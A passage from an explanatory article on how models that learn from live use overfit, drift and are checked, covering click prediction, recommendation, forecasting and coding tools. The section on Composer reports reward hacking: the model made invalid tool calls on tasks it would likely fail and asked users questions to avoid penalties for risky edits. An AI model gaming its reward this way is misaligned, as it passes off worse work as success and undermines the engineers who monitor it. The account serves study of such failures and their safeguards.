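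All of these methods calculate the changes from examples, usually with gradient steps. In *Delta N-gram*, Wu (2026) instead trained a small network to calculate changes to the table as the model reads, without gradient steps during use. In a test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all 16 stored facts remained available after the model stored a second fact, compared with 2 to 4 of 16 for gradient updates. But when the questions were paraphrased, the model answered only 2 of 16 correctly, the same as with an empty table.

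The method was stable on a much longer stream but learned almost nothing from it. After the larger Qwen model processed 35,000 examples from the seven languages, its accuracy on earlier languages fell by only 0.26 or 0.52 points, depending on the version. But reading a language's own examples had not improved accuracy on that language, so there was little to forget. Representations on mathematics and code changed by 32.8% on average, compared with 20.75% from gradient updates to the table. Much of this change came from a few table rows for formatting text that every example used. Clearing the changes to eight of those rows removed over 98% of the disturbance to mathematics in the model's second layer, but also removed the improvement in mathematics loss they had brought.

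## Evidence from systems that learn in live use

The methods for storing invented facts are still laboratory work, but companies have let models learn from their own traffic for well over a decade, mostly to predict clicks. Their accounts cover billions of real events from sources that drift. They are also hard to interpret, because the companies sell the products and choose which results to publish. None of the accounts of click prediction, recommendation and coding tools below gives the loss on data the model had already seen, so readers can't calculate a generalisation gap from them. They mostly show whether models that kept updating did better than models that didn't.

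### Click prediction at Google

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system Google then used for search adverts. When someone searched, an auction chose which adverts to show, based partly on each one's predicted probability of a click. The model that made these predictions was a logistic regression with billions of coefficients, and its online algorithm needed to see each training example only once. Recommendation systems have since moved to deep networks, so the paper is evidence about a method, not about what Google runs today.

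Google's engineers generally used next-step loss, which they called progressive validation, instead of a held-out set. The learner already had to make a prediction to compute its gradient, so the program could save these predictions with almost no extra computation and score them hour by hour. Testing on all the data mattered because small improvements were valuable and take a great deal of data to detect.

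The engineers did not rely on raw log loss, however, because it depends on the click rate. A perfect predictor has a log loss of 0.693 if people click on half of the adverts they see, but 0.098 if they click on 2%. Click rates differ between countries and over the day, so the loss can fall when the predictions have not improved. The same problem arose with the two label learners. The engineers therefore reported each model's loss as a percentage change from a baseline model and compared models only on the same data. They also split the results by country, topic and page layout, since a small overall gain can hide worse predictions for one group. Comparing a model with a baseline reveals excess loss only if the baseline does not have the same fault.

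The largest gain in the paper that bears on overfitting came from the learning rate. Each coefficient had its own rate, which fell as evidence about that coefficient accumulated:

rate = α/(β + √(sum of its past squared gradients))

When each coefficient has its own learning rate, the coefficient for a common word soon takes small steps that average out noise, while the one for a rare word stays responsive. Separate rates cut AucLoss (one minus the AUC ranking score) by 11.2% compared with a single shared rate, in a setting where the engineers considered 1% large. But a coefficient's rate never rises, so the model would be slow to adapt if a common feature changed its meaning. The engineers chose the learning-rate parameter α by progressive validation, which would lead to a larger value on a stream that drifted quickly.

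McMahan and colleagues tried dropout, removing between 10% and 50% of the features at random during training, and found that it gave no benefit and usually hurt performance. They suggest that when features are sparse and labels are noisy, dropout mostly reduces the data available for learning. Komatsuzaki likewise found that regularisation only slowed learning in language models trained in one pass over their data.

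In some of Google's models, half of all distinct features occurred only once in billions of examples. Such a feature can help a model memorise one click but not predict another. Leaving out each feature until it had occurred more than twice cut memory use by 66% and raised AucLoss by only 0.008%. Rare IDs were much more useful in Alibaba's click model, although Google left out only very rare features.

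### What faster updates gained at ByteDance

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes the recommendation system of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The model first trains on stored data in one pass. After deployment it keeps training on what users do, and the system copies the changed weights to the version that serves users. It copies the vectors of recently active users and items every few minutes. The other weights change slowly, so it copies them once a day.

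To measure the value of frequent copying, the researchers simulated it on a public dataset of advert clicks from seven days. They trained a model on five days and split the other two into blocks. For each block, the program copied the latest weights to the serving model, scored that model on the block, and only then used the block for training. This is the predict-then-update loop with blocks in place of single items. The table gives the average AUC in percent.

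| Time between updates | With online training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Online training performed better at every interval, but most of the gain came from updating the model at all, not from updating it more often. Shortening the interval from five hours to one hour added 0.12 points, and halving it to 30 minutes added another 0.02.

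In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The best relative gain in simulation was below 0.5%. Liu and colleagues do not say how often the batch-trained model in the live test was retrained, and comparison with a very stale model would make any updating look good. The two models also served different traffic, and each helped choose the adverts on which it was then scored, so the test breaks Google's rule of comparing models only on the same data. The test is good evidence that updating helped, but its estimate of the size of the gain is unreliable.

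Monolith also gives every ID its own vector, whereas many systems make IDs share vectors to save memory. Liu and colleagues report that this did not cause overfitting, even after several passes over 25 million film ratings. The click models' failure on their second pass depended on rare IDs, which may explain the difference, since the film data contain on average about 154 ratings per user and 423 per film.

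### Machines, repairs and heating

Industrial forecasters usually face slower streams, and most published evidence about them is retrospective. Researchers replay recorded data in time order and compare what different methods would have predicted. Every method gets the same data, but the forecasts have no effect on what happens next.

Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, worked with data from Bosch, the engineering company. Factories often cannot keep old data for retraining because of its volume or storage rules, so ordinary replay is unavailable. Their method, ReCL, recovers approximate old examples from the network's own weights. In theory, a classifier that trains long enough on data it can separate ends up with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Its weights then depend mathematically on those examples,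 so a program can search for inputs that would have produced those weights. ReCL then mixes the reconstructed examples with the new ones.

Janetzky and colleagues report large gains on public image sets, a public industrial data set and predictive maintenance for a high-volume precision-machining process at Bosch. They then applied the method to Bosch's streaming machine data. The precision-machining test is a retrospective comparison on recorded data, so it does not show what would have happened if Bosch had used the forecasts to decide which machines to service. The method depends on the network having stored its training examples, so that storage is useful here. This agrees with Nikolaou's finding that stored detail does harm only when it affects predictions on new inputs.

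Retraining does not help every model, even when the source has changed. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) tested eight forecasting set-ups on district heating data from 2021 to 2024, after initial training on data from 2020, and retrained the models whenever a statistical test detected drift. On average, retraining reduced the error by 4.4% in 2021 and by 18.4% in 2024, as the original training data grew older. It cut the error of one model built from decision trees from 30.0% of the average load to 19.3%. But it made a simple feed-forward network and DLinear worse. Plain online updating had also harmed DLinear in the experiments by Lau and colleagues.

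Two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, had the lowest errors. They took the recent history as input and were not trained on the heating data. For this problem, giving a model recent data as input worked better than updating its weights on that data.

*Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* reports that a model trained on vehicle repair data from 2013–2020 predicted repair times with 19.55% accuracy. After five passes at a low learning rate over data from January to April 2021, its accuracy on later months was 34.08%. A single update is weak evidence that a low learning rate protects older knowledge, since any damage would build up over many updates.

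### Coding tools that train on their users' reactions

The best-documented language products that learn from live use come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which they can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they train the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Cursor released the resulting version in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

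This differs from predicting the next word, because the stream does not contain the right answer. The user reacts only to the suggestion that appeared, and nobody learns how another one would have fared. Cursor therefore uses reinforcement learning, which makes actions more or less likely according to a numerical reward. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

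0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Cursor trains with policy gradient, which gives an unbiased estimate of how to raise the reward only if the data come from the current model. After each update, the old suggestions are samples from the previous model. Aitchison's argument about fresh items has the same form, but here the items go stale as soon as the model changes. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, about 25 to 33 million arrive in that time.

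The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain came from suppressing suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps programmers who find those suggestions distracting, but it is not the same as writing better code.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a heavy emphasis on acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions from its Copilot assistant. GitHub therefore also began to optimise for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code, and that number rose by 20%.

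Daily Dose of Data Science reports that Cursor described a similar process in March 2026 for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, they turn billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, and test the result before release. They keep the data as fresh as possible because the reward is noisy and older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

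In live A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These tests control for changes in the users, since both versions were used during the same weeks for the same kinds of work. They do not show how much the live data contributed, because Cursor reports no comparison with a version that received the same amount of further training on simulated tasks. Cursor also gives no margins of error.

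### Two ways Composer gained reward without doing better work

At first, the training process discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Training penalized valid attempts that failed but not invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues corrected this by counting invalid calls as failures.

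The other case was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Sometimes a question is the right response, but the reward did not discourage asking too many. Without a change to the reward, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the trend in its monitoring and made that change.

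Neither case is overfitting in the sense of memorising old data or following noise, because every item was fresh and came from the model being trained. Composer fitted a faulty measure of success, and more fresh data would have made it fit that measure more closely. A next-word predictor has some protection against this, because its target is the word that came next. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test and that each exploit works like a bug report. The questions are a poor example of their argument, since engineers found the problem by watching the editing rate, not through the reward. An agent that avoids risky edits would also tend to raise the share of its edits that survive, which is a figure Cursor reports as a gain.

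Cursor's accounts may not describe its current product. In November 2026, the menu on the company's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok under its models. The accounts also come from people promoting the method, and a team that tried live training and gave it up would have little reason to write about it.

It is less clear whether the leading chat assistants learn in this way. In the Tab account, Cursor says that "most other LLM providers" train on fixed data sets or paid labellers' work and release a named model every few months. That is a competitor's description from 2025, and it does not establish what those companies do in late 2026. Users can't tell from a chatbot's behaviour either, since one that remembers last week's conversation may only be reading saved notes. Even Composer does not learn item by item, because its weights are frozen between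 releases.

### When the model shapes its own stream

In all these live systems, the model's output affects the data it learns from next. An advert that the model ranks low gets few views, and a suggestion that Tab does not make gets no reaction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this general situation performative prediction in 2020.

Suppose two adverts appeal equally to everyone. A site has a top slot, where people click on either advert 6% of the time, and a lower slot, where they click 3% of the time. The model keeps one estimated click rate per advert, ignoring the slot, and the site puts the advert with the higher estimate on top. A chance early click gives advert A the lead. From then on, A gets clicks 6% of the time and B 3%. The estimates settle at those values, and no predictor could achieve a lower next-step loss on that stream.

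The model has nevertheless followed noise. On an ordinary stream with an unchanging source, a learner that updates slowly averages out an early chance fluctuation. Here the site acted on the fluctuation and made it a real pattern in the data, so the generalisation gap and the excess loss on the stream both tend to zero. If the site assigned the slots at random, each advert would be clicked 4.5% of the time, and both estimates would be wrong by 1.5 points. Giving the model each advert's slot as an input would fix this example, but the same thing can happen through any choice that the model influences but is not given.

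Perdomo and colleagues would call this model performatively stable, because it is the best predictor for the data that its own use produces. Another model might have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce. The example has a second stable state, with B on top. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for well-behaved losses, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough.

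A feedback loop can also look like drift. Suppose the site gives an advert more prominence as its predicted click rate p rises, so that the true rate becomes 2% + 0.6p. If the model first predicts 2%, the observed rate is 3.2%. With repeated retraining, the observed rate rises to 3.92%, then 4.35%, and approaches 5%. An engineer might conclude that people had come to like the advert and raise the learning rate to keep up, although their tastes had not changed.

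McMahan and colleagues recognised the problem in 2013. Their system had a correction layer that adjusted predicted click rates to match observed ones. Corrected predictions change which adverts win the auction, and they wrote that this feedback loop made it impossible to guarantee the layer's effect without strong assumptions. They also noted that the system must sometimes show adverts about which it has little data. This costs money in the short run, but it provides the data needed to find out whether the model is wrong about an advert like B.

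### The checks operators use

Operators describe several safeguards, and each one covers different faults.

| Check | Fault it can detect | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step loss against a baseline on the same items | Following noise, or adapting too slowly | Any fault that the baseline shares |
| A frozen model serving some of the users | Updates that do net harm on current traffic | Loss of abilities that current users rarely need |
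| Fixed tests before each release | Forgetting of the abilities tested | Poor fit to current traffic |
| Outcomes measured after a delay | Tricks that win only immediate approval | Harm that takes longer than the delay |
| Random choices for a small share of traffic | Predictions that come true only through the model's own decisions | Faults too small to show in a small sample |

Cursor tests each new version of Composer, including on its own coding benchmark, and releases it only if the tests show no significant regression. A fixed test is most valuable for a model that learns from recent users, because it covers work those users may not have asked for. The test can lose this value if engineers keep choosing versions by their scores on it.

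The failures that a comparison with a frozen model can detect depend on the metric. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's loop for code completion, in which an A/B test of acceptance rates decides whether the trained model replaces the original. The test can detect updates that followed noise, because these would do badly with new users. But because acceptance is also the training signal, the test cannot detect a model that has learned to win acceptance with trivial suggestions. The number of characters that remain in the code some time later is harder to inflate this way.

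*Predictive Repair Management* and Google's click model also rely on small update steps. Limiting step size doesn't detect problems, and it slows the response to drift, so it needs to be paired with a check that would show the model falling behind.

Old cases can also be used to test directly for forgetting. *ESCROW* (2026) studied an agent for company workflows that works from a stored bank, which maintainers revise using feedback from production. The experiment replayed four successive 15-day periods of this feedback, each with 210 cases. When the system kept no record of the cases it had solved, its success rate on them fell from 0.857 to 0.7 over the four rounds, as later revisions brought back old failures. When it kept those cases and checked each revision against them, the rate held at about 0.84. Success on new cases was about the same either way. The test was offline and changed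 a bank rather than model weights, but it ran both versions on identical cases, a cleaner comparison than most reports from live systems offer.

Rollback restores an earlier copy of the model after something has gone wrong. Monolith saves its weights once a day, and Liu and colleagues were surprised to find almost no loss of quality compared with more frequent saving. They explain that the weights are spread over many machines. With 1,000 machines and a daily failure rate of 0.01%, one fails about every ten days and loses a day of feedback from 15,000 of 15 million users. Hardware failures therefore do little damage, but a harmful update would reach every machine, and returning to yesterday's copy would discard a day of learning from all the users. Rollback also might not work, because a fault like Composer's growing preference for questions builds up over many versions, and yesterday's copy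 may already contain most of it.
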